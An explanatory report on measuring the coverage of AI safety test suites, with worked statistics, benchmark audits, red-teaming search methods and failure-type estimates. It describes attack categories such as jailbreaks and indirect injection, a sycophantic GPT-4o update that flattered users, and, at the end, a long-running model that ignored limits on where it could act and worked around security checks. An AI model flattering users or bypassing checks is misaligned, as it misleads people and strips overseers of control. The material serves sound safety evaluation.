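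A fixed core is a group of test cases that the team never changes and reports separately from the rest. It keeps results comparable over time while the team updates the other tests freely. The core should come from a broad sample of prompts, not from one model's failures, and should be large enough to detect the declines that matter. It becomes less informative with age, because recent models may pass all of it and its prompts may leak into training data. A steady pass rate near 100% on an old core is therefore weak evidence of safety.

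Keeping tests hidden slows their leakage into training data. In July 2026 NIST announced a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts can supply datasets and developers can submit models. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test whether models refuse harmful requests. NIST cautions that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

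When prompts are hidden, outsiders can't check whether they are sensible or whether the verdicts are correct. Secrecy is also easily lost, because a tester who sends hidden prompts to a model on its developer's servers reveals them to the developer. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the prompts, keep the rest private, and release old ones as new ones replace them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test, which depends on how realistic the prompts are.

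## Counting coverage by category

The invented suite has test cases in all five of its categories, from 200 in A to 10 in E, so its coverage is 100% by the loosest definition. Stricter definitions lower it to 60% or zero.

### How a test case gets its category

In the simplest method, the person who writes a test case chooses its category. A team that imports thousands of prompts from other suites may instead have a model assign the categories and have people check a sample.

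Many prompts fit several categories. A request for help hiding tracking software on a wife's phone, for example, involves privacy, domestic abuse and illegal behaviour. If the team counts it in all three categories, the counts will add up to more than the number of test cases. If the team counts it only once, the other two categories will appear to have less coverage than they do. Either rule works if the team states which one it used.

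The counts should include only test cases that produced a verdict. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which people drew a stronger conclusion than their evidence supported, including a software release check that passed based on checks it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the error.

### From any test to enough tests

The basic formula is

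coverage = categories with at least m test cases / all categories

If m is 1, one prompt is enough to cover a category. A better minimum depends on what the team wants to claim if the model passes every test. The table uses the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a perfect score and assumes independent test cases.

| Claim that a perfect score should support | Test cases needed | Categories with enough | Coverage |
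|---|---|---|---|
| None (any test counts) | 1 | A to E | 100% |
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | A to D | 80% |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | A to C | 60% |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | None | 0% |

Category E has the highest pass rate in the suite but the weakest evidence. Its ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. A manager scanning the pass rates for problems would skip E, although the team has hardly tested it.

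Small categories are easy to create by accident. Naik's *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI* (2026), a public dashboard, is designed to test each model on 400 attack prompts a week and report results for 22 risk categories, or about 18 prompts per category. The dashboard's target is an attack success rate below 5%, but a model that passes all 18 prompts in a category could still have a true rate as high as about 15%.

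The minimum should be higher for more dangerous categories. A team might accept 59 test cases for crude jokes but want to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for weapons, which takes 2,995 passes and no failures. It can also weight the coverage figure itself:

weighted coverage = total weight of categories with enough test cases / total weight of all categories

Suppose failures in categories D and E are five times as serious as failures elsewhere. With a minimum of 59 test cases per category, weighting by seriousness lowers coverage from 60% to 3/13, or 23%, because D and E are the two categories with too few tests. The team should publish the unweighted figure as well.

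### Combinations of risk and situation

Counts by risk category don't show whether a team tested in several languages or over long conversations. A model may refuse a request in English but comply in another language, or refuse after one message but comply after twenty.

Suppose the team wants to test its five risk categories in six languages, with five types of attack, three conversation lengths, and both with and without tools. That makes

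5 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 900 combinations

The 400 test cases could cover at most 44% of the 900 combinations, even if each tested a different one. Category E has 180 combinations but only ten test cases. A suite with thirty test cases for each combination would need 27,000 in total.

Pairwise coverage, a target borrowed from software testing, needs fewer test cases than testing every combination. It requires only that every pair of values from different dimensions, such as Hindi and role-play, or fraud and a long conversation, appear together in at least one test case. The grid below covers every such pair for three risks, three languages and three attack types.

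| | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Plain request | Role-play | Encoded text |
| Fraud | Role-play | Encoded text | Plain request |
| Weapons | Encoded text | Plain request | Role-play |

Each attack type appears once in every row and once in every column, so nine test cases cover all the pairs. Covering all the combinations would take 27. For the larger plan, 30 well-chosen test cases can cover every pair, compared with 900 for every combination.

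The grid has no test that combines fraud, Swahili and role-play, so it would miss a failure that needs all three. A single test per pair is also less informative for a language model than for ordinary software, where settings that trigger a bug usually do so every time. One test for each of the 900 combinations would be a reasonable compromise, because it would give every pair at least 30 test cases. The team could then add more tests for combinations it has particular reason to worry about, such as hidden instructions in a long conversation with an agent that can send email. It should also exclude impossible combinations from the total, such as an attack through a tool's output when the model has no tools.

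### Why an audit found both 25% and 80% coverage

The choice of formula made a large difference in an audit of public attack benchmarks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, started with 932 papers on LLM security. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that works on a model already in use, which produced 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack reduced these to 2,521. The well-known attack GCG had appeared under 29 names.

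The researchers sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types. They found examples of 401 types in the papers and added the other 106 from the security literature and their own reasoning about threats. They then placed every type in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The table shows the number of types in each cell, with bold for cells that at least one of three major benchmarks tests.

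| Attacker's target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Iyer and colleagues mapped the benchmarks onto the matrix by reading their documentation. HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods, covers four cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells as each other, in the indirect injection column. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells (25%), or 4 if the partly covered cells are excluded. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

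The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so coverage weighted by attack types is about 80%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the benchmarks concentrate on the cells that researchers have studied most.

The 25% figure doesn't show that concentration, because it counts a cell with 125 attack types the same as a cell with one. It also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. If they had split service disruption into two rows, coverage would be 20%. If they had instead split the top row by type of harm, and HarmBench tested both halves, it would be 33%.

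The 80% figure doesn't show how little of each cell the benchmarks test. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 attack types, and its 18 methods can match at most 18 of them. Weighting cells by attack types also gives little weight to threats that few people have published on. One published attack in the bottom row made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. None of the six benchmarks would detect this threat to a company's computing bill, because they check the content of a response, not the computation used to produce it.

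One cell also casts doubt on the weights. The taxonomy has no attack types for stealing information by indirect injection, so the weighted formula does not count the 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases that cover it.

Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and found 92% correct (95% interval: 87.4% to 95.0%). When the experts independently labelled 115 attacks, they chose the same attack type 70% of the time and the same cell 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same 200 attacks as Gemini and chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. People mapped the benchmarks by hand, so these disagreements don't change the count of six cells, but they show that the boundaries between techniques are unclear.

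Iyer and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The papers were all in English and came from one database with no published selection criteria. The collection included only eight of the 26 relevant papers cited in an independent survey, although the taxonomy already included the techniques in the other 18. In a spot check, the extraction missed 9 of 85 attacks, mostly lesser-known ones. A different set of rows and columns would produce different coverage figures, and private test suites may cover some of the empty cells.

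### Well-covered categories with narrow tests

A category can have many benchmarks that all test it in the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 40 benchmarks had each of ten risks as a main target, then compared the benchmarks' methods. Five of the ten risks appear below.

| Risk | Benchmarks | What the tests have in common |
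|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | All run in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | The six dedicated benchmarks all test attacks |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | All run in sandboxes |
| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | Mostly physical hazards in simulated homes |
| Robustness | 0 | Seven benchmarks touch on it as a side issue |

The memory benchmarks test whether an attacker can plant harmful content that an agent later retrieves. An agent can also lose a safety rule without an attack. If it runs out of room for its conversation history, it may summarise the history and omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". None of the seven benchmarks tests for this.

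Of the 40 benchmarks in the collection, 34 use sandboxes, and 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent is still useful. Only two weight failures by severity. In the others, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same risk and the same two cells of the attack matrix, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the 100% as real vulnerability, partly because the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But they calculated the rate by subtracting a security score from one. If that score actually recorded successful attacks, all the AgentDojo results would be reversed, but the rankings would still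 agree across workplaces. A reversal would also undermine the paper's broader finding that the four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance. A coverage table would show only that two benchmarks test for injection, whether the cause is a scoring error or a real difference between the tests.

The labels in this analysis are less certain than those in the attack audit, because only one author assigned them. Three AI models then reviewed the labels and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. According to the paper, this figure probably overstates the labels' reliability, since the models could see the existing labels.

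### Mapping benchmarks to the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a taxonomy, which lists capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that may contribute to large-scale risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the code. The table applies the coverage formula to their counts.

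| Minimum number of questions | Categories with enough | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| 59 | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 of 22 | 27% |

The five empty categories are evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. Offensive cyber capabilities had 31 questions and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities had 17, while the tendency to hallucinate had more than 100,000.

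Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not enough to show compliance with the EU's rules. That is surely right for these six, but most of them test general knowledge and reasoning, so large gaps in their coverage of dangerous capabilities are unsurprising. Some other public benchmarks do test such capabilities. The collection that Li and colleagues studied includes RepliBench, which tests self-replication, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

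Some categories with many questions are less well covered than they look. The code's category for processing multiple modalities, such as images and sound, had 9,502 questions, or 81% of the capability labels. Most of those questions contain only text describing something visual, such as a geometry diagram. The hallucination count is also inflated, because the labelling treated wrong answers to ordinary exam questions as hallucinations.

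Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels. On 597 questions that people had also labelled, its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These good scores come almost entirely from the common categories. A sample that small has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 17 questions labelled as CBRN. If the model wrongly gave that label to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false labels, more than the 17 questions in the category.

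Rare categories therefore need the most careful checking, for the same reason that rare failures do when a judge raises false alarms. In the invented suite, people could check all ten labels in category E in a few minutes. If two were wrong, only eight test cases would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 25.9% to 31.2%.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Software engineers have long studied the similar question of whether tests that run more of a program find more of its bugs. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches (the alternative paths it can take) that a test suite runs. A test can't find a bug in code it never runs, but it can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

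In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling tests from five large Java programs. They introduced small faults into the programs and measured how many each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, but much of the advantage came from having more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

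*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, later challenged that method by showing that correlations among suites of equal size can be misleading. For one real bug, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Since nearly every suite then finds the bug, the correlation will be modest even if coverage matters a great deal.

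Chen and colleagues instead built suites by adding tests that raised coverage. On 231 real bugs, these suites were more likely to find the bug than random suites of the same size. But when the researchers cut a suite that had found a bug down to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the bug. This suggests that filling an empty category is worth a safety team's effort, but that it is risky to delete "redundant" test cases just because every category would still have some.

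Studies of released software give less reason for confidence in coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises an analysis of 100 open-source Java projects that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release.

The value of coverage also depends on how the tests define correct behaviour. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. When the tests were written from correct code, models with higher branch coverage also found more real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak. When the code already contained the bug, coverage was a poor predictor of bug detection in any comparison, partly because the models wrote tests that required the faulty behaviour as if it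 were correct. A safety team that bases its pass rules on what the current model does can make the same mistake, and count failures as passes in a category it reports as covered.

Coverage of a written specification is the closest parallel to coverage of a list of risks. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measured how much of a programming task's description a set of tests covered. Sets with higher coverage tended to find more faults. With three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detection by seven to nine percentage points. With more tests, the gain disappeared because detection was already high.

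This evidence supports spreading a small number of tests widely, but not treating full coverage as a sign of safety. A single test leaves far more of a safety category unexamined than of a line of code, because a line is one specific instruction and a category such as "self-harm" includes an unlimited number of possible prompts. The number of categories is also less fixed than the number of lines, so a team can raise its coverage by merging an empty category with one that has tests. Even a suite with excellent coverage may show that a model is dangerous, so readers need the results as well as the counts.

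### What a taxonomy is good for

A taxonomy is still useful because it shows what is missing. An empty row would reveal that a test set has no prompts on service disruption, which is easy to miss in an unsorted collection of 400. Iyer and colleagues planned a benchmark around one empty cell in their matrix, service disruption through instructions. They took 13 attack types from the taxonomy and used published attacks to work out what the benchmark would have to measure, including token count, response time and cost. A taxonomy can only reveal missing coverage for risks already on the list, so a team needs other methods to find the rest.

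A team can also give each category a named owner, who sets the minimum number of test cases, checks the labels and decides what to do about failures. In the invented suite, the owner of category E would have to explain why ten test cases are enough. A regulator with a shared list of categories can ask every developer the same question.

To make those conversations useful, the coverage table should include more than a count. For category E, it could give the number of test cases (ten), the number of distinct scenarios behind them, the languages and attack types they include, and the 25.9% upper bound on the failure rate next to the 100% pass rate.

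## Finding failures that the suite does not test for

Coverage is measured against a list of categories, so a risk that nobody listed can't lower it. If all five categories in the invented suite have enough test cases, its coverage is 100%. If the team then learns of a sixth risk and adds it to the list, coverage drops to 83%, even though the tests haven't changed.

Sorting test cases into a fixed list of categories can also hide failures that the list leaves out. Someone who has to file every case under one of five headings will put an odd one wherever it fits best, where it looks like an ordinary case. An "other" category helps a little, because the team can read through it for patterns, but it contains only cases that somebody thought to write or report. To find the rest, a team has to start from something other than the list, such as the tools an agent can use, the results of an automated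 search or records of real conversations.

### SafeAudit

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a system that starts from a description of an agent's tools. It also needs the agent itself and an existing benchmark for the same tools. SafeAudit generates new scenarios and estimates how many of them involve dangers that the benchmark doesn't cover.

An LLM first lists multi-step workflows that a user might start and works out where each could go wrong. In one example from the paper, a user asks an email agent to forward a confidential financial report to the billing head. The contact search returns two people with that title, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent sends the report to whichever comes first. Nobody intends any harm, so a suite built around malicious users would probably not include this case. The LLM then turns each failure pattern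 into concrete test cases with different users and business settings. The main experiment used 25 patterns with 20 test cases each, for a total of 500 in every environment (a simulated setting such as an email account or a travel service).

SafeAudit next decides which of these the benchmark already covers. For each of the benchmark's own cases, an LLM writes a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent that failure. A program repeatedly picks the rule that fixes the most remaining cases, and a person removes duplicates. This left 7 to 20 rules per environment for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. SafeAudit then adds a rule to the agent's instructions, runs the generated scenarios, drops the ones that a judge model now marks as safe, and tries the next rule on the rest. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated scenarios that are still unsafe after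 the last rule. SafeAudit assumes that if the rules prevent every failure in the benchmark but not the one in a generated scenario, the benchmark probably contains nothing like it.

Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety, in four environments each. They used three fairly weak models as agents: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they generated the same number of scenarios in two other ways. DirectGen prompts an LLM for failures in a single step, without working through the workflows. SIRAJ, an earlier method they adapted, generates scenarios from a fixed list of risk categories. The table shows the uncovered rate averaged over the four environments and three agents.

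| Benchmark | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| All three | 13% | 22% | 31% |

The paper's headline finding, that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe cases uncovered, is true of the overall average. But the rate exceeded 20% in only 19 of the 36 combinations of environment and agent, and it was below 20% in all 12 combinations for AgentHarm.

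In the bottom row, the figure is 13%, 22% or 31% depending on which generator wrote the scenarios, even though the benchmarks, agents and rules are the same. The denominator is the set of generated scenarios, and nobody knows how these relate to all the situations an agent could meet. SafeAudit also had an advantage because its instructions, unlike DirectGen's, tell the LLM to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block. In some of its scenarios, the user has explicitly given up the right to confirm a choice, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that then goes ahead has done anything wrong.

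When GPT-4.1 replaced the original judge, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% in the email environment and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% in the banking environment. SafeAudit still found more than the baseline with either judge. This design is especially vulnerable to a judge that consistently mistakes a harmless scenario for an unsafe one, because no rule can make that scenario pass, so it is counted as uncovered.

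The uncovered rate also depends on how well the agent follows rules. In a further test on five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the average uncovered rate was 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B. The audit covered the same benchmark both times, so much of the difference must come from how well each model applies a rule to a situation that the rule doesn't quite describe. The uncovered rate also leaves out many intermittent failures, because the paper's algorithm removes a scenario from the pool the first time the agent handles it safely. With 12 rules, the agent gets 12 attempts, so a scenario that it fails 90% of the time would still be in the pool after all 12 only 28% of the time.

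Chen and colleagues separately checked whether the uncovered scenarios were new. They classified each one by how the fault arose, at what stage of the agent's work, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the scenarios differed from everything in the benchmark by this classification. The others resembled existing benchmark cases, so the rules had failed to prevent a known kind of failure. An uncovered rate of 31% therefore overestimates what the benchmark lacks, at least for these scenarios.

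They also found that the uncovered rate rose as they increased the number of scenarios from 10 to 100, and they interpret this as growing coverage of the unsafe possibilities. This argument is weak because a percentage should stay roughly level as a sample grows, unless the later scenarios are harder. A rising count of distinct failure patterns would be better evidence.

For a safety team, the list of uncovered scenarios is more useful than the percentage, because someone can remove the unrealistic scenarios and add the rest to the suite. The team could also run the audit on its own suite, since the method needs only the test cases and the tool descriptions.

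### Searching for varied failures

An automated attacker that tries only to maximise harm tends to find one kind of attack that works and then repeat it. Several methods counter this by rewarding variety. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the problem, groups prompts by the similarity of their text and lets the groups develop separately.

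A more common approach is quality-diversity search, which Mitra used on the Gemma models. The tester supplies some starting prompts, a judge and a grid of attack features, and the search returns the most harmful attack it found for each cell. Mitra's grid had 288 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and eight categories of harm. But the tester has to choose the features in advance, so the grid is a taxonomy too, and the search doesn't cover types of attack that have no cell.

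The results of a search also depend heavily on luck. In Mitra's three searches on Gemma 4, the success rates for copyright attacks were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. A team that ran only the first search would have concluded that copyright was not a problem. One search on another model produced no attacks in one harm category. Several short searches from different starting points are therefore safer than one long search.

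Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested how much a search loses by seeking varied failures. Their tool, STELLAR-D, describes each prompt by its content, its style (such as slang or politeness) and its distortions (such as spelling mistakes). It picks random combinations of these features, has an LLM write a prompt to match each one, sends the prompts to the system and scores the responses. It then makes new combinations from the ones that came closest to causing a failure. The tool archives every sufficiently new failure and favours later prompts that differ from those in the archive. It also replaces some of the prompts that caused no failure with fresh ones to keep the search from stalling.

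The researchers ran more than a million tests on systems for general chat, in-car navigation and control of vehicle functions. In nearly all configurations, guided search found many more failures than random testing. Rewarding variety reduced the number of failures found but widened the range of failure types in all three areas. This is usually worthwhile for a safety team, because the hundredth failure of a known type adds little. Because a tool can find fewer failures but more types, the number of failures found is a poor way to compare two search tools.

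Sorokin and colleagues calculate that testing every combination of eight features with five values each would take more than 20 days. Their search avoids testing every combination, but it measures variety by how much the text of the prompts differs. How much two prompts differ doesn't show whether they expose the same fault, so people still have to sort the results by cause.

A team should report more than the success rate of such a search. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends also tracking how varied the attacks are, because a model that learns repeatedly from a narrowing set of outputs can stop producing the rare ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how different each failure is from known attacks, whether it recurs in independent trials, and how many reported failures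 experts reject. The last two matter because a wide search will also find outputs that the judge wrongly counts as failures.

### Comparing the suite with real use

People use chatbots in ways that test writers don't expect. A team with access to conversation records can draw a random sample, label the conversations and the test cases by topic, language and length, and compare how common each label is in the two sets. The table below shows such a comparison between the 400 invented test cases and a sample of conversations, also invented.

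| Feature | Share of conversations | Share of suite | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 60% | 95% | 380 |
| In Hindi | 15% | 1% | 4 |
| First message over 1,000 characters | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| More than ten messages | 20% | 0% | 0 |

The suite has four test cases for the 15% of conversations that are in Hindi. Even if the model passes all four, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in Hindi is 53%. The suite provides no evidence about long conversations.

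Prompt length is easy to overlook when checking a suite's coverage. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 safety prompts in Kazakh, fills a gap in language coverage and has about 520 prompts in each of its 11 categories. The prompts average six words, with a maximum of 16. The paper describes them as similar to typical user queries, which may be right for short questions. But a suite made of such prompts can't show how a model responds to a harmful request on the third page of a pasted document.

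The two shares don't have to match. AICompanionBench, a test set of conversations with AI companions, has far more sexual content than self-harm, and *AICompanionBench* attributes this imbalance to real use. A test set with the same proportions as real use has few cases on a rare but serious subject, so a team can add more, provided it reports them separately from the sample it uses to estimate ordinary failure rates.

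Many teams test long conversations with a model that plays the user, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes a way to check. An LLM reads each real conversation and extracts what the user wanted. A simulated user then pursues the same goal with the chatbot, and the researchers compare the two sets of behaviour. Since the goals are the same, any difference comes from how the simulated user pursues them. It might, for example, be more polite or give up sooner. The check can't reveal missing topics, because it takes its topics from the real conversations.

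Comparing the suite with real use has limits that better labelling won't remove. Conversation records are private, so outside testers rarely have them and developers have to restrict who reads them. The records also describe only the product's current users. A new product has no records, and a new feature can change what people ask for. A sample of conversations will miss most very rare requests, however dangerous they are.

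### Estimating how many failure types remain

A team that has found many failures can estimate how likely the next one is to be of a new type. Suppose testers have collected 200 failures and sorted them by cause into 40 types, 12 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a type they haven't seen is

number of types seen once / number of failures = 12/200 = 6%

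This works if the failures could have arrived in any order, because each was then equally likely to come last. Twelve of the 200 are of a type that appears only once, so the chance that the last one was of a new type is 12 in 200. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

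The estimate is slightly too high on average. In the two sums below, which run over all types, p is a type's share of all failures and n is the number of failures used for the estimate. The first sum is the expected value of the estimate, and the second is the average true chance that the next failure is of a new type.

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) ≥ Σ p(1 − p)^n

The 6% is a share of future failures, not of prompts. If the model fails on 3.5% of prompts, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is 6% of 3.5%, or about one in 480. The 6% could be a single missing type or 600 missing types that each make up 0.01% of failures. It also doesn't measure severity, and the missing types could include the worst one.

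An extension called the Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types will turn up in a further batch. If the batch is t times the size of the original sample, the prediction is

t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

Suppose 8 of the 40 types appeared twice and 5 appeared three times. For another 100 failures, t is 0.5, and the first three terms give 6 − 2 + 0.6, so between four and five new types. A team can weigh that against the effort of finding 100 more failures. The formula becomes unstable when t is above 1, so a team can't use it to predict the results of a search much larger than the one already done.

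Both estimates are uncertain because they depend on a few rare types. With 8 types seen twice, a standard approximation gives the 6% estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11%. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) show in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* how fragile the estimate is in a very small sample. They asked a language model the same question 15 times and got answers with six different meanings, three of which appeared once. The estimate is 3/15, or 20%, but one more or one fewer meaning that appeared once would have made it 27% or 13%. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when rare types dominate the sample. In their simulations, it estimated this chance about as well as the ordinary method, so a larger sample is probably the better remedy.

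### What the estimate assumes

The Good–Turing calculation treats the failures as independent draws from a source that doesn't change. It also requires testers to sort failures consistently. If they split one common type into ten narrow ones, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, just as redrawing the cells changed the coverage figure in the audit of attack benchmarks.

The source of the failures determines what the estimate means. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to reports from people trying out software before its release. If those people resemble later users, the formula estimates the chance that the next defect a user encounters is an unknown one. When the failures come from an automated tool, it estimates the chance that the tool will find something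 new, which may have little to do with what users do. The paper's "upper bound" holds only on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples.

The estimate assumes a fixed source of failures, so it may not hold when the search method changes. If all 200 failures came from role-play attacks, the 6% applies to further role-play attacks. After a switch to encoded text, most of the first failures could be new types. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester and no better tool, which excludes more inventive attackers.

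Searches that learn as they go cause a subtler problem, because the source of their prompts keeps changing. If an automated attacker found the easiest type of failure and produced 800 more examples of it, the 12 rare types would still have one example each, and the estimate would fall to 12/1,000, or 1.2%, even though the team had learned nothing about the missing types. A search that rewards variety pushes the estimate too high, because it steers towards rare types. For a usable estimate, a team should set aside a batch of prompts drawn at random from a fixed source and count only the failures from that batch.

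Researchers have studied how to estimate undiscovered failures most closely in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared the task to surveying a rainforest, where ecologists use the rare species they have found to estimate how many are still missing. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the ecologists' estimators were reasonably accurate, even though AFL adapts to what it finds. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The later result is more relevant to red teaming, because attackers nearly always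 adapt.

The estimate can also be far too high if one test reveals many new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which a single run enters a rarely visited area and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, and their estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.03. On real programs, its typical error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. The same correction would suit tests of agents, where one long conversation can go wrong in several ways. If the 200 failures came from 150 conversations, and the 12 rare types from seven of those, the estimate would be 7/150, or 4.7%.

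Red-teaming studies mostly report simpler measures, such as the number of categories in which they found a failure. Related ideas are starting to appear elsewhere in machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to cover situations that a system has met too few times to be reliable, as well as those it has never met. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an agent. After 150 consecutive conversations without a new kind of situation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. The count must restart if the mix of tasks changes.

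A quiet period can also mean that people have stopped reporting. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) calls this "silence-induced false stability". A safety team that relies on user reports should therefore check that the number of reports hasn't dropped before it treats the absence of new failure types as reassuring.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In two incidents at OpenAI, nobody found the gap in testing until the product was already in use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

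According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the usual tests had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. A small user trial also looked positive, but people tend to like a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy may well improve the results of such a trial. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

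This failure came from a risk that OpenAI already knew about. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had research projects on related subjects. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its tests did not cover it. A team can look for this kind of gap with little effort by going through its own policy line by line and asking which test would fail if the model broke each rule.

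More test cases in the existing categories would not have helped, since the failure involved ordinary users and the model's general manner. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand. The last change is probably the most useful for catching the next unexpected failure, because a person can notice something wrong without a category for it.

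### The long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described a failure that its tests had missed for a different reason. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes ignored limits on where it was allowed to act and worked around security checks that blocked it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when blocked.

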